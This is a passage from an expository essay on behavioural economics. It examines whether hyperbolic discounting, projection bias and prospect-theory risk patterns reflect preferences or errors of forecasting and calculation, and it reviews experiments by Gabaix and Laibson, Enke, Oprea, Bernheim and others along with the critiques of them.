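The first row looks like ordinary discounting. In the second, a mediocre reward looks better from a distance than up close. In the third, a harm seems neutral when it is ten periods away and mildly pleasant when it is thirty periods away. Someone who usually enjoys conferences might agree in January to a dull one in November, and regret it as November approaches. Someone who only discounted future rewards would also care less about the distant conference, but would never mistake it for a good one.

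People will underestimate a rare severe event when events of that kind are usually mild. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver can barely see a pothole in the distance. She would lose 2 units of utility by swerving now and 4 by hitting the hole, but with most potholes she would lose only about 1. If the variance of her error is nine times that of her prior, her estimate moves on average only a tenth of the way from the usual loss to the true one, to 1.3. She drives on and hits the hole because she underestimated the loss, not because she cared too little about the next few seconds.

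### How much depends on the noise

The hyperbolic curve comes from assuming that noise variance grows linearly with delay, but the discount rate also falls with delay if the variance grows more slowly. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call "heroic". If future rewards were equally hard to imagine at any delay, the model would give the beta-delta formula with δ = 1, and β would be 0.5 if the noise variance equaled the prior variance. The shape of someone's discount curve is therefore weak evidence about whether noise produced it, because a theorist can choose a pattern of noise to fit almost any curve.

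Gabaix and Laibson also derive as-if discounting from limited computation, so the noise need not come from a lack of information. Suppose that a future event has N features that affect its value, and that a person works out n of them and assumes the rest are average. Her estimate reflects only a fraction n/N of any difference between this event and a typical one, so D(t) = n/N. Suppose also that she has 40 steps of thought available, and that working out one feature takes one step for each period of delay. If the event has 20 features, she can work out all of them at a delay of two periods, four at ten periods and two at twenty, so D(t) falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.1. Beyond a delay of two periods, D(t) follows a hyperbola.

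If a person can choose how much to think, her best policy may be to spend less total effort on distant events, because each feature of them takes more effort to work out. This holds if the benefit of working out further features does not fall too quickly. A student who thinks harder about tonight's dinner than about a pension could be using her effort well. But Gabaix and Laibson say they have no evidence on how the effort of imagining the future grows with distance, and other assumptions about that effort give beta-delta or exponential discounting instead.

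They also imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard discounting model to many choices between early and late rewards. This scientist would recover D(t) exactly but mistake it for the person's impatience. To separate impatience from the effect of noisy forecasts, a researcher has to change how well people can forecast, or find out whether they want protection from their future selves.

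### Monkeys that wait in one task and not in another

If discounting comes from poor forecasts, it should vary with how familiar the task is. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested four rhesus monkeys on two computer tasks in the same sessions. The first was a standard test of impatience, in which each monkey chose between a smaller drink soon and a larger one up to six seconds later. A blank pause after the drink made every trial equally long, so a monkey that always took the larger drink would have earned the most. Instead, the monkeys discounted steeply, with fitted hyperbolic rates of 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, depending on the monkey.

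The second task imitated feeding from a bush. Each time a monkey stayed, it got a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. If it left, it got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, and then the drinks returned to full size. An impatient monkey should stay too long, because the benefit of leaving is delayed. All four monkeys left much earlier than their discount rates in the first task predicted. A formula for earning the most per second, with no parameters fitted to the monkeys, predicted their departures better. If steep discounting reflected an animal's general impatience, a monkey should also have stayed longer in the second task on days when it was less patient in the first, but Blanchard and Hayden found no such correlation.

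This is strong evidence that the first task did not measure a general time preference, but it is less clearly evidence for noisy forecasts. One monkey had done more than 10,000 practice trials of the choice task before the comparison, and the other three had trained on it extensively for an earlier study. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, that much experience should have reduced the discounting. Blanchard and Hayden say their data are consistent with the conjecture that animals have difficulty understanding the structure of such tasks. A monkey that never connects the blank pause with its choice misunderstands the task, and repeating the task may not correct the misunderstanding.

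*Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) found a similar difference in people, who made better decisions in two experiments when the format of the options resembled foraging. Gabaix and Laibson also cite a finding that capuchin monkeys and young children become less patient when one token stands for several pieces of food. Adults, who are used to symbols, do not. Gabaix and Laibson expect discount rates to correlate only weakly between areas of life, because someone may forecast well in one and badly in another. Studies have found such weak correlations, but they would also appear if people were truly more patient about their health than about money, or if researchers measured discount rates badly.

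### Time to think, practice at imagining, and distraction

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) told people their options and then made some of them wait before choosing. Waiting made decisions substantially less short-sighted in several experiments, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In one experiment, people divided unpleasant work between the present and a later date, and those who had an hour to decide put off less of it. Neither exponential discounting nor present bias predicts this, because both treat impatience as fixed and people who wait face the same options and dates as people who don't. Imas and colleagues show that a simplified version of Gabaix and Laibson's model does predict it.

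The wait might also work by letting excitement or reluctance fade. Gabaix and Laibson report two other results that count somewhat against this. First, the extra hour had little effect on decisions unrelated to the work, which should also have changed if people's emotions had cooled in general. Second, when people had to wait longer, those better at processing information chose more patiently.

Training people to imagine the future also seems to make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite field experiments in which practice at visualising future outcomes changed how much people invested in their health or businesses. They also cite a laboratory study in which images of a future period made people value rewards in that period more. Simple information can help too. Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer sent older American workers an explanation of how their Social Security payments would increase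 if they retired later. A year later, the share still working was four percentage points higher among these workers than among those who weren't sent it.

These studies mostly concern futures that people would be glad to have, so they don't show whether the training improved forecasts or simply made the future more attractive. Better forecasts should sometimes make the future less attractive. In the table above, a clearer picture lowers the value of the dull conference, so a person who imagined it properly should decline. Experimenters could test this by helping people imagine distant rewards that are worse than usual for their kind. The model predicts that people would become less willing to wait for these rewards, whereas they would become more willing if the training made all futures more attractive.

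Distraction should make forecasts worse. If distracted people give less weight to what they imagine, they should take more gains early and put off more losses, because distant losses look milder. *Cognitive Load and Discounting* (Chen, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, tested both predictions on about 200 people online. They chose between gaining $2 today and gaining an amount from $1.25 to $3 in a month, or between losing similar amounts at the same two dates. While choosing, they had to keep in mind a puzzle that was hard for one group and easy for the other. The group with the hard puzzle took gains early more often, as predicted. The difference for losses was small and did not go in the predicted direction.

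The hard puzzles may not have been hard enough, since the group given them still solved about 83 per cent, against 90 per cent in the other group. But losses provide a more useful test than gains, because distracted people might take a gain early just by picking whichever option comes first. Chen describes earlier results on distraction and discounting as mixed, while Gabaix and Laibson cite only supporting ones. It is also unclear what people in such experiments have to forecast, since the amounts are on the screen. They may be unsure what $3 will be worth to them in a month, but some of the difficulty probably lies in the calculation itself, because similar patterns appear in choices without a delay.

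### Do people want to tie their own hands?

The sharpest prediction of Gabaix and Laibson's model is that people never give up an option unless someone pays them to. People who merely forecast badly expect to know more by the time they choose, and to use that knowledge well. They therefore have no more reason to pay to remove a future option than people who fear that a payer will default.

The small market for pure commitments fits this prediction. Website blockers and personal trainers are the usual examples, and most people use neither. Mortgages force people to save, but people take them out to buy houses. In experiments, however, many people accept commitments. Across 31 empirical studies of contracts that let people penalise themselves or restrict their own future choices, an average of 35 per cent accepted penalties and 46 per cent accepted restrictions. These contracts offered no financial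 reward, so a person whose only problem was noisy forecasting should have refused them all.

Gabaix and Laibson reply that demand for commitment is weak, and that most experiments find little or no willingness to pay for it. Several well-known experiments do find this, but the model predicts no demand at all, and accepting a penalty that one may have to pay is already a way of paying for commitment. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes could open a savings account with regular instalments and a penalty that they set themselves. The account greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of those who took it up defaulted and lost money. They evidently foresaw some difficulty in keeping to the plan, but misjudged how large the penalty had to be.

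However, some of the demand for commitment contracts may come from noise. In an experiment on gym attendance, about half of the people who took up a contract that penalised them for going too little also took up one that penalised them for going too much, although no consistent self-control problem would explain wanting both. A person unsure of what a contract is worth may accept it by mistake, or to please the experimenter, so take-up rates overstate how many people want to restrain themselves.

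Even so, forecasting mistakes probably don't account for all discounting, and Gabaix and Laibson do not claim that they do. They left present bias out of their model to isolate the effect of poor foresight, but say that both exist. They propose separating the two by watching people learn. With experience, a person who forecasts badly should discount less and still not want commitment, while a person with a self-control problem should discount as much as before and come to want commitment.

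Some behaviour that economists usually attribute to temptation may occur without it. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, show that competing lenders would penalise early spending even if borrowers had consistent preferences and their patience varied at random. Such penalties therefore do not prove that borrowers have inconsistent preferences.

### Other routes to the same curve

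A patient person may also prefer an early reward because a later one might never arrive. If a reward has a known and constant risk λ of being lost in each period, its chance of surviving for t periods is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens when the person does not know λ. If they think low risks are likelier than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

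∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt), integrating over all λ from zero upwards.

This is the same hyperbola, with k in place of α. A reward that has survived a long time was probably never at much risk, so each further period of waiting reduces its value by a smaller proportion.

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens as time passes. With k = 0.1 and both rewards exposed to the same risk, a person who is thirty periods from the 6 and forty from the 8 values them at 1.5 and 1.6, and prefers the 8. Thirty periods later neither has been lost, so the person thinks the risk is lower than they first feared. The chance that the 8 survives another ten periods is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, which makes it worth 6.4, still more than 6, so they stick to their plan. Uncertainty about a single fixed risk explains why people discount a new offer hyperbolically, but not why someone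 would change their mind about an old one. In 2005, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin used another form of uncertainty, in which the reward may come earlier than expected.

Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Microfoundations of Discounting*, object that these models require a specific form of uncertainty, and that they fail when the real risk of non-payment is negligible, as experimenters try to ensure. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because participants' choices depend on how much they trust the experimenter. Gabaix and Laibson suggest asking participants how likely they think payment is. Risk also differs from noise in how it changes with experience. After years of dealing with a customer, a shopkeeper may trust that customer more or less, whereas experience of forecasting should only improve forecasts.

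Adamou and colleagues propose an account that involves no risk or forecasting error, in which people choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest. In the simplest version, a person divides each payment by the time until it arrives. Offered $100 in one month or $120 in two, they compare $100 a month with $60 a month and take the first. Offered $100 in twelve months or $120 in thirteen, they compare $8.33 with $9.23 and wait. This makes sense if taking the earlier payment frees them to earn something else, as finishing a short job does for a day labourer, but less sense for a gift, which people can accept without giving up their time. Taken literally, this version also implies that as the delay before the earlier payment approaches zero, a person would accept it however small it was. But unlike the other accounts, it predicts that people should discount less if they cannot start anything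 new until the later date.

### Predicting one's own feelings

In the basic model people imagine a future reward and correct for typical values. They also have another source of evidence, which is how they feel about the reward now. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described in 2003 how people rely on it too much, and called this projection bias. In their simplest formula, a person who is in one state and is predicting their tastes in another expects

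predicted utility = (1 − γ) × utility in the future state + γ × utility in the present state,

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the prediction is accurate, and at γ = 1 the person expects to feel just as they do now.

One of their main examples was an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Among those who would be full, 26 per cent chose an unhealthy snack if they were full when choosing, and 42 per cent did if they were hungry. Among those who were hungry when choosing and would be hungry when the snack arrived, 78 per cent did. People took account of how they would feel the next week, but being hungry when choosing moved the choices of those who would be full about 30 per cent of the way towards the choices of those who would be hungry.

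Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang looked for the same bias outside the laboratory in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). They studied orders for returnable cold-weather items such as coats and gloves. If cold weather on the day of the order makes people overestimate how much they will want a coat, they should return more of the coats they ordered on very cold days. Conlin and colleagues estimated that customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item when the temperature on the order date was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower. The effect is small, but returns are good evidence of error because the customers reversed their own decisions.

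Gabaix and Laibson show why someone with noisy forecasts would use their present feelings to predict their future ones. They divide the utility of a good at each date into an average, a part that lasts and a part that is gone by the next date. A man drinking coffee this morning knows how much he is enjoying it, but not how much of the enjoyment comes from a lasting taste for coffee and how much from having slept badly. Since some of it will probably last, his present enjoyment is evidence of how much he will enjoy coffee next month. The weight he should give this evidence depends on how well he can imagine next month directly.

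Suppose the utility of coffee has a variance of 1, half of it due to a stable taste. If the noise in his simulation also has a variance of 1, the best estimate puts a weight of 0.43 on what he imagines and 0.29 on how he feels now, with the rest on the average. If the noise variance rises to 4, the weight on what he imagines falls to 0.16 and the weight on how he feels now rises to 0.42. A person who forecasts poorly will therefore appear both more impatient and more influenced by present moods. Separate theories of impatience and projection do not predict this.

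But the weights in this example are the best ones available, so they explain why people use their present feelings but not why they rely on them too much. The office workers knew what time of day their snack would come, and catalogue customers know that weather changes. To explain the bias, Gabaix and Laibson have to assume that people also overestimate how long their present tastes will last. Noisy forecasts then make this mistake worse, because people rely more on the present when they can't imagine the future clearly.

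People make a different error when they predict their own emotions, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being given or refused a permanent post. The professors expected to be much less happy if they were refused. But former assistant professors who had been refused were not reliably less happy than those who had been successful. Gilbert and Wilson later used the term "impact bias" for the tendency to overestimate how strong or lasting an emotion will be. They attributed it partly to people's failure to foresee how well they will cope, and partly to their thinking about the event and forgetting the rest of their lives.

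Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that some of this bias comes from how researchers ask the question. Researchers typically ask people how happy they will be in general after an election, and later ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues found that most people take the first question to be about how they will feel when thinking about the result, so their forecast and their later report concern different things. When the researchers asked specifically about feelings towards an election result or an exam grade both times, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Explaining the general question more clearly also reduced the overestimate.

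In *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without this flaw, and they disputed how Levine and colleagues had selected and classified earlier research. The two sides disagree more about measurement than about decisions. Levine and colleagues found that people can predict how they will feel when they think about losing an election. But a person deciding how hard to work to avoid a loss also needs to know how often they will think about it.

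Where the impact bias is real, it conflicts with the simplest version of as-if discounting. If people move their forecasts towards a typical value, they should underestimate how strong distant feelings will be, whereas the impact bias is an overestimate. The two findings are compatible if people are wrong about the typical value. Suppose that being refused a permanent post lowers people's happiness by 3 points on average, but everyone believes it usually lowers it by 8. A forecast that moves towards 8 will be too gloomy, and more so the further away the decision is. Leaving out features of the future can have the same effect if the omitted ones, such as new friends or another job, tend to make the refusal less painful. Thinking longer about the refusal would not help such a person much if they only pictured it more vividly, but talking to someone who had been through it might.

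## Experiments that remove delay and risk but keep the calculation

Someone may undervalue $50 due next year partly because they can't foresee what it will be worth to them, and partly because combining an amount with a length of time is difficult. To separate these causes, economists have used tasks that require much the same calculation as valuing a delayed payment or a gamble but pay a fixed sum immediately. Each task has one right answer, so any other answer is a mistake whatever the person's values are. An anomaly such as hyperbolic discounting should disappear in these tasks if it comes from poor foresight, impatience, temptation or doubt about the future, but remain if it comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

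### Payments that shrink instead of waiting

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave 500 people online two sets of 18 tasks, in random order. In the delay tasks, people valued a sum such as $50 in 12 months. Each row of a list offered a choice between this sum and an earlier payment, which fell by $2 per row. The row where people switched from the earlier payment to the later sum showed how much they valued the later sum. In the other set, called atemporal mirrors, people valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time, and paid immediately. That is worth 50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64, so anyone who turned down $32 to get it lost money. The delay payments were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years, but one participant in five could earn a bonus that depended on their choices.

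People discounted too much when a payment shrank a few times and too little when it shrank many times. To compare the two sets, Enke and colleagues converted each answer into an annual discount rate, treating each shrinking as a month:

annual rate = 1 − (earlier amount / later amount)^(12 / months).

Correct answers to the mirrors would give a rate of 38.7 per cent at every length, but the rate from participants' actual answers fell by 4.8 percentage points with each additional year's worth of shrinking. In the delay tasks it fell by 5.6 points per year, so the mirrors reproduced 86 per cent of the decline that economists usually attribute to hyperbolic preferences.

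A small pull towards the middle of the list is enough to produce this pattern. For $50, the list runs from $50 down to $2, so its middle is $26. Suppose a person's answers lie on average four fifths of the way from $26 to the right answer.

| Times shrunk | Correct value | Average answer | Implied shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.60 | 12.8% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.71 | 4.2% |
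| 84 | $1.62 | $6.50 | 2.4% |

The true rate is 4 per cent throughout, but the answers look like those of someone who is very impatient over a month and rather patient over seven years. Any other shortcut that responds too weakly to the number of steps would have a similar effect, and Enke and colleagues do not claim to know which shortcut people use.

People who gave low values in one set of tasks tended to give low values in the other. Enke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between a person's answers to matching problems, after removing differences between problems so that long delays and many shrinkings could not produce the result by themselves. This is high for research on discounting, and comparable to the correlation found when people answer the same questions about delayed money twice, several months apart. Personal taste should not affect the value of a shrunken payment,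 so they conclude that the same errors affect both tasks. However, some of the correlation could come from habits in filling in lists, such as always switching early, which people may not carry over to decisions outside an experiment.

### Asking people whether they trust their own answers

The delay tasks have no right answers, but people may know when they have answered badly. Enke and colleagues therefore measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's stated doubt that their choice was best by their own standards. If a participant's switch implied that $50 in a year was worth between $36 and $38 today, the researchers asked on the next screen how certain the participant was, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they valued it in that range. They used a separate question to check that participants understood this to be about their valuation and not about whether the money would arrive.

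When 645 people valued hypothetical delayed money, they expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions. When the same list appeared twice, they gave a different answer 60 per cent of the time. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 among the uncertain answers and by a factor of 2 among the certain ones. Results were similar for another 500 people who made such choices over food delivery vouchers, some of which they actually received. Every voucher appeared in the person's account within hours, even if they could not use it for months, so a voucher for later use was no less likely to arrive than one for early use.

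Enke and colleagues then compared decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency with all the others. Discount rates declined only a tenth as much in the first group, and they infer that valuation errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. The correlation does not justify this conclusion, because people who answer with certainty may also differ in their values. A comparison within individuals partly answers this objection, since the same person's answers responded less to the length of the delay when that person was less certain than usual.

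Making the task harder gives better evidence of cause and effect. Enke and colleagues gave 302 people choices in which either the payments or the dates were written as arithmetic, so that $40 became (4 × 8 / 2) + (8 × 9 / 2) − 12, and allowed them 25 seconds. Average cognitive uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 per cent. People became more impatient over short delays, and their discount rates fell faster as the delay grew, so difficulty can cause hyperbolic answers. How much it contributes when the amount and date are written plainly, as in "$40 in one year", depends on how hard people already find that question. The mirrors are more informative about this.

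These results also limit what noisy forecasts can explain. Valuing a mirror doesn't require imagining the future, so a model in which noise grows with the passage of time cannot account for the pattern in mirror valuations. Enke and colleagues note that such models would need to be reinterpreted so that the noise comes from combining amounts and delays.

### A present bias that nobody had

Economists often measure present bias by fitting the beta-delta formula to choices at many delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted it to the mirrors, they got the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85, although the true β is 1 because nothing in a mirror is delayed. Economists would normally interpret a β of 0.85 in ordinary data as strong present bias. In the delay tasks, the estimated β was 0.87 for answers given with certainty and 0.72 for the rest, so errors probably exaggerate present bias there too.

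Measuring present bias with a front-end delay design avoids this problem. The researcher asks about the same length of wait twice, once starting now and once starting later. For example, a person might compare money today with money in six months, and then money in six months with money in twelve. If they discount by a steady 4 per cent a month, $50 at the end of either wait is worth $39.14 at its start. The pull towards $26 lowers both answers equally, to $36.51, so the comparison correctly shows no present bias.

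Using this design, Enke and colleagues found that moving both payments into the future lowered the annual discount rate by 3 to 4 points in all three samples. The effect was no larger for answers people were unsure about, and making the task harder did not increase it. In the mirrors, the corresponding effect was 3.8 points in the opposite direction, so calculation errors may hide some present bias. People therefore seem to treat immediate money differently, though much less so than the fitted values of β imply. Poor foresight could still explain some of the remaining effect, but if so, people do not seem to be aware of it, since their stated doubt did not predict the effect.

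### Gambles with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, had already applied the idea to two of the best-known findings about risk, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. In the fourfold pattern, people tend to pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a gain and less than it for a large chance, and both tendencies reverse for losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes this as giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain.

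Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the riskless version, the experimenter opens all 100 and pays their average, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing either version properly means combining the amounts with the numbers of boxes, but only the lottery's value should depend on a person's attitude to risk. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 riskless versions, again using lists. The study had 673 participants, including people in several variations and in an early run with a mistake in its instructions.

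On average, people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with 10 boxes of $25 and undervalued those with 90, as if they were misjudging probabilities, even though mirrors involve none. They also behaved as if averse to losses when no loss was possible. People who showed these patterns strongly in the mirrors tended to show them strongly in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes caused by complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. He also concluded that policy should not cater to these mistakes.

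### Were the participants confused?

In February 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu circulated a critical re-analysis of Oprea's data (announced in Wu 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries pay before valuing the lotteries, and the same four about mirrors before valuing the mirrors. Seventy-five per cent of them made at least one error. Among those who made no errors, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

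On the research methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn attributes much of the fourfold pattern in the mirrors to careless answers drifting towards the middle of the list. In Oprea's study, 21 per cent of participants valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it, or made a similar error, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. A mirror with $25 in ten of its 100 boxes is worth $2.50, and one with $25 in 90 boxes is worth $22.50, so almost any careless answer is too high for the first and too low for the second. The drift that makes steady shrinkage look hyperbolic can therefore also make valuations of mirrors resemble misjudgements of lotteries.

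Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, defended his results on two grounds. He argued that early errors do not show that participants were still confused when the valuations began, because he had written the questions to train them, correcting each error before they could go on. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half during the training. He also showed that, among participants who made no errors on the questions, the mirror anomalies vanish only at the median. Their mean valuations still departed from the correct ones in the direction of prospect theory on every task, and their valuation errors in mirrors still predicted their behaviour in lotteries.

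The means show that a sizeable minority of these participants made mistakes, but not that a particular shortcut caused them. Oprea stresses that about 75 per cent of departures from the average payoff were in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Yet if people picked answers at random between $0 and $25, 90 per cent of answers would err in that direction for 10 boxes and 75 per cent for 25 boxes. In their revision of July 2025, Banki and colleagues added that such noise would also produce a correlation between a person's answers on lotteries and on mirrors, because careless people are careless in both.

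Oprea replies that low-effort answers are among the errors he set out to detect. If people also value lotteries carelessly, for whatever reason, their valuations are a poor guide to their taste for risk. This is a fair point about his own participants, but it applies to earlier research only if the participants there were about as careless, and the gap between 21 and 3 per cent suggests that they were not.

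In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, posted later in 2025, Sohn and his co-authors reached a similar verdict on the method. In their test, 55 per cent of people assigned a lower value to 90 boxes of $25 than to 10, far above Simonsohn's 21 per cent, presumably because the tests differed. Those people's random choices accounted for most of the mirror anomalies, while the others valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

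### Does a riskless parallel count against prospect theory?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Peter Wakker (2025) accepts that people make similar errors with and without risk but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that probability weighting and loss aversion were rational or peculiar to gambles. They based both on general features of perception, such as the way people judge temperature or brightness by comparison with what they are used to, so they would have expected the same patterns in riskless tasks. Wakker argues that preferences about risk can share features with other preferences and still be preferences about risk, just as humans share most of their genes with other apes and are still human.

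Much of this disagreement concerns the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas Wakker, like many economists, uses it for whatever people choose, including their mistakes. Both believe that probability weighting is a poor guide to what is good for someone. Wakker recommends using prospect theory to estimate how much a person distorts probabilities and then removing the distortion from their choices. If the experiments show that the distortion is an error, the two positions lead to similar advice for anyone trying to learn values from choices.

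### When people can see that there is no risk

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues ran a larger test in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In their gambles, people chose between a certain amount and a chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the certain amount half the time. In the riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

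At first, people chose similarly in the gambles and the riskless versions, taking the certain amount 76 per cent of the time in the gambles and the corresponding option 64 per cent of the time in the riskless versions. Bernheim and colleagues also looked for the common ratio effect, which is related to the Allais paradox. In this effect, people take more risk when both options become much less likely to pay. The effect was nearly as large in the riskless tasks as in the gambles. By Oprea's reasoning, caution over small sums would therefore be largely a mistake.

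But the resemblance faded when people understood what they were choosing. In one condition, they first filled in a table of each ticket's possible payments and their probabilities. Wrong choices in the riskless tasks then fell from 24 to 11 per cent, while caution in the gambles was as strong as before. People who filled in the table correctly for a riskless task chose the larger sum 97 per cent of the time, while those who did so for a gamble still took the certain amount 75 per cent of the time. Bernheim and colleagues also tried separating the two kinds of task and prominently reminding people that the riskless ones involved no risk. Across these approaches, they found little resemblance once people were not confused, and concluded that most of the original resemblance had come from people mistaking riskless tasks for gambles.

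Some of the remaining errors came from people distrusting their own arithmetic. When people filled in the table correctly but still chose the smaller sum, and only one option required a calculation, they picked the option that needed none 68 per cent of the time. A person who is unsure whether 0.8 × 30 is 24 faces a kind of risk and may reasonably avoid it. Since these errors reflect actual caution, they don't show that caution in gambles is a mistake.

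The tables may also have made the riskless tasks too easy to test the calculation that might go wrong in a gamble. Risk itself seems to make calculation harder. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa asked people to name a price for a firm that might have a high or a low value. In another version, the same price went to two firms, one of each value. For anyone indifferent to risk, the calculation for maximising profit was the same in both versions, but people chose much better with two certain firms than with one uncertain one. People who make no errors on a clearly presented riskless task could therefore still make errors in the corresponding gamble, though their success on the riskless task would be no evidence that they do.

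### What people mean when they say they are unsure

Bernheim and colleagues also tested stated confidence as a way to detect errors. People were more confident when they took the certain amount than when they gambled. Discarding low-confidence choices would therefore make people look even more cautious about small stakes, and would suggest that their willingness to gamble was the mistake. The riskless tasks in the same experiment supported the opposite conclusion.

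Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had doubts about their choices, using eight possible reasons that they had first explained with examples. Four of these, such as having misunderstood the options or used an unreliable shortcut, meant that the person might have chosen badly. For gambles, one of those four was the top reason, alone or in a tie, in only 22 per cent of the choices examined. The most common top reason, at 50 per cent, was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble, however well someone chooses. The 22 per cent rose to 38 when the researchers asked about confidence with a question that Enke and others had developed, which refers explicitly to the best decision given one's preferences.

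This problem may be smaller for choices involving delays, which Bernheim and colleagues did not study. Enke and colleagues told people to assume that hypothetical payments would certainly arrive and checked that they understood the question about uncertainty, so fear of a bad outcome should have mattered less. But someone may still doubt their answer for reasons other than a calculation error, because they can't tell how much they will need $50 next year or because they are nearly indifferent between the two payments. Cognitive uncertainty shows which answers deserve less trust, but not what a better answer would have been.

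### How much is calculation error?

The evidence on delay is stronger than the evidence on risk. A participant can easily mistake 100 boxes of money for a lottery, especially after valuing a dozen lotteries made of the same boxes, but is less likely to read "$50 shrunk 12 times" as a promise to pay in a year. In the delay studies, the mirrors, people's stated doubts, their inconsistencies and the harder versions of the task all support the same conclusion. In the risk studies, the mirrors and people's stated confidence support different conclusions, and the mirror results depend heavily on whether participants understood the task.

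The estimates for delay, 86 per cent from the mirrors and at least 90 from the comparison of certain and uncertain answers, concern how fast discount rates fall as delays grow. They do not mean that nine tenths of impatience is a mistake, because someone who answered every question perfectly could still discount the future at a high, steady rate. The experiments cannot show whether people should do so. The use of lists may also partly account for the figures. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that studies in which people instead divide a budget between two dates often find a β of about 1. If a list helps to create the pattern, people may not show it when they decide whether to save or borrow.

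We can't yet defend a comparable figure for risk. Careless or mistaken valuation distorts some measurements, especially when people value complicated descriptions on a list. But people remained cautious over small sums despite every attempt by Bernheim and colleagues to make the choice clear. This caution could still come from an imprecise sense of how large the sums are, which a correctly filled-in table would not rule out.

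An adviser can most safely test whether a client favours the present by asking about two waits of equal length, one starting today and one starting in six months. If the adviser compares a one-month wait with a seven-year wait, they may mistake the client's trouble with arithmetic for a wish to have the money now.

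## Planning several steps ahead with limited depth

Many decisions are harder to evaluate than a single payment because they lead to further decisions. For example, an unpaid internship may be worth taking only if it leads to a job that the person then applies for and accepts. To value the internship exactly, the person would have to compare every sequence of choices that could follow it.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a person has b options at each step, there are b^n sequences of n steps. Choosing between two options a day for 20 days gives 1,048,576 sequences, and someone who considered one every second would need about 12 days to consider them all. One more day of choices would double that time. Simon's count of the variations in chess was so large for the same reason.

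Some long problems can be solved without checking every sequence. If many sequences pass through the same few positions, a person can work backwards from the end, as the house seller can from the last day, and note the best value they can get from each position. In a game with six positions and two moves from each, there are 256 sequences of eight moves but only 48 values to note, one for each position at each step. But few people can keep 48 numbers in their heads, and chess has far too many positions to list. People therefore need shortcuts, which can change how much an option seems to be worth.

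### Looking a few steps ahead

A person can work out the next few steps and use a rough estimate for everything after them. The number of steps they work out is their planning depth, h. They then value a position s as

V_h(s) = the largest value, over all available actions a, of r(s, a) + V_{h−1}(s′), with V_0 = the rough estimate,

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a and s′ is the position it leads to.

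Suppose path A gives a reward of −70 and then 140, while path B gives 20 and then −20. In total, A is worth 70 and B is worth 0. Someone who looks one step ahead and counts the rest as zero values A at −70 and B at 20, and takes B. Someone with the same reward function who looks two steps ahead takes A.

A good estimate of later payments can make up for a lack of depth. Path A's first payment is 90 lower than path B's, but its second is 160 higher. A one-step planner will choose A, as a two-step planner does, if its estimate captures more than 56 per cent of the difference in second payments.

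Limited depth can also cause a preference reversal. Suppose someone who looks two steps ahead must choose between A and B a day early, and the wait uses up one of the two steps. They see only the first payment on each path, so they choose B. A day later they see both payments and want A. Studies of discounting usually find the opposite reversal, from A to B.

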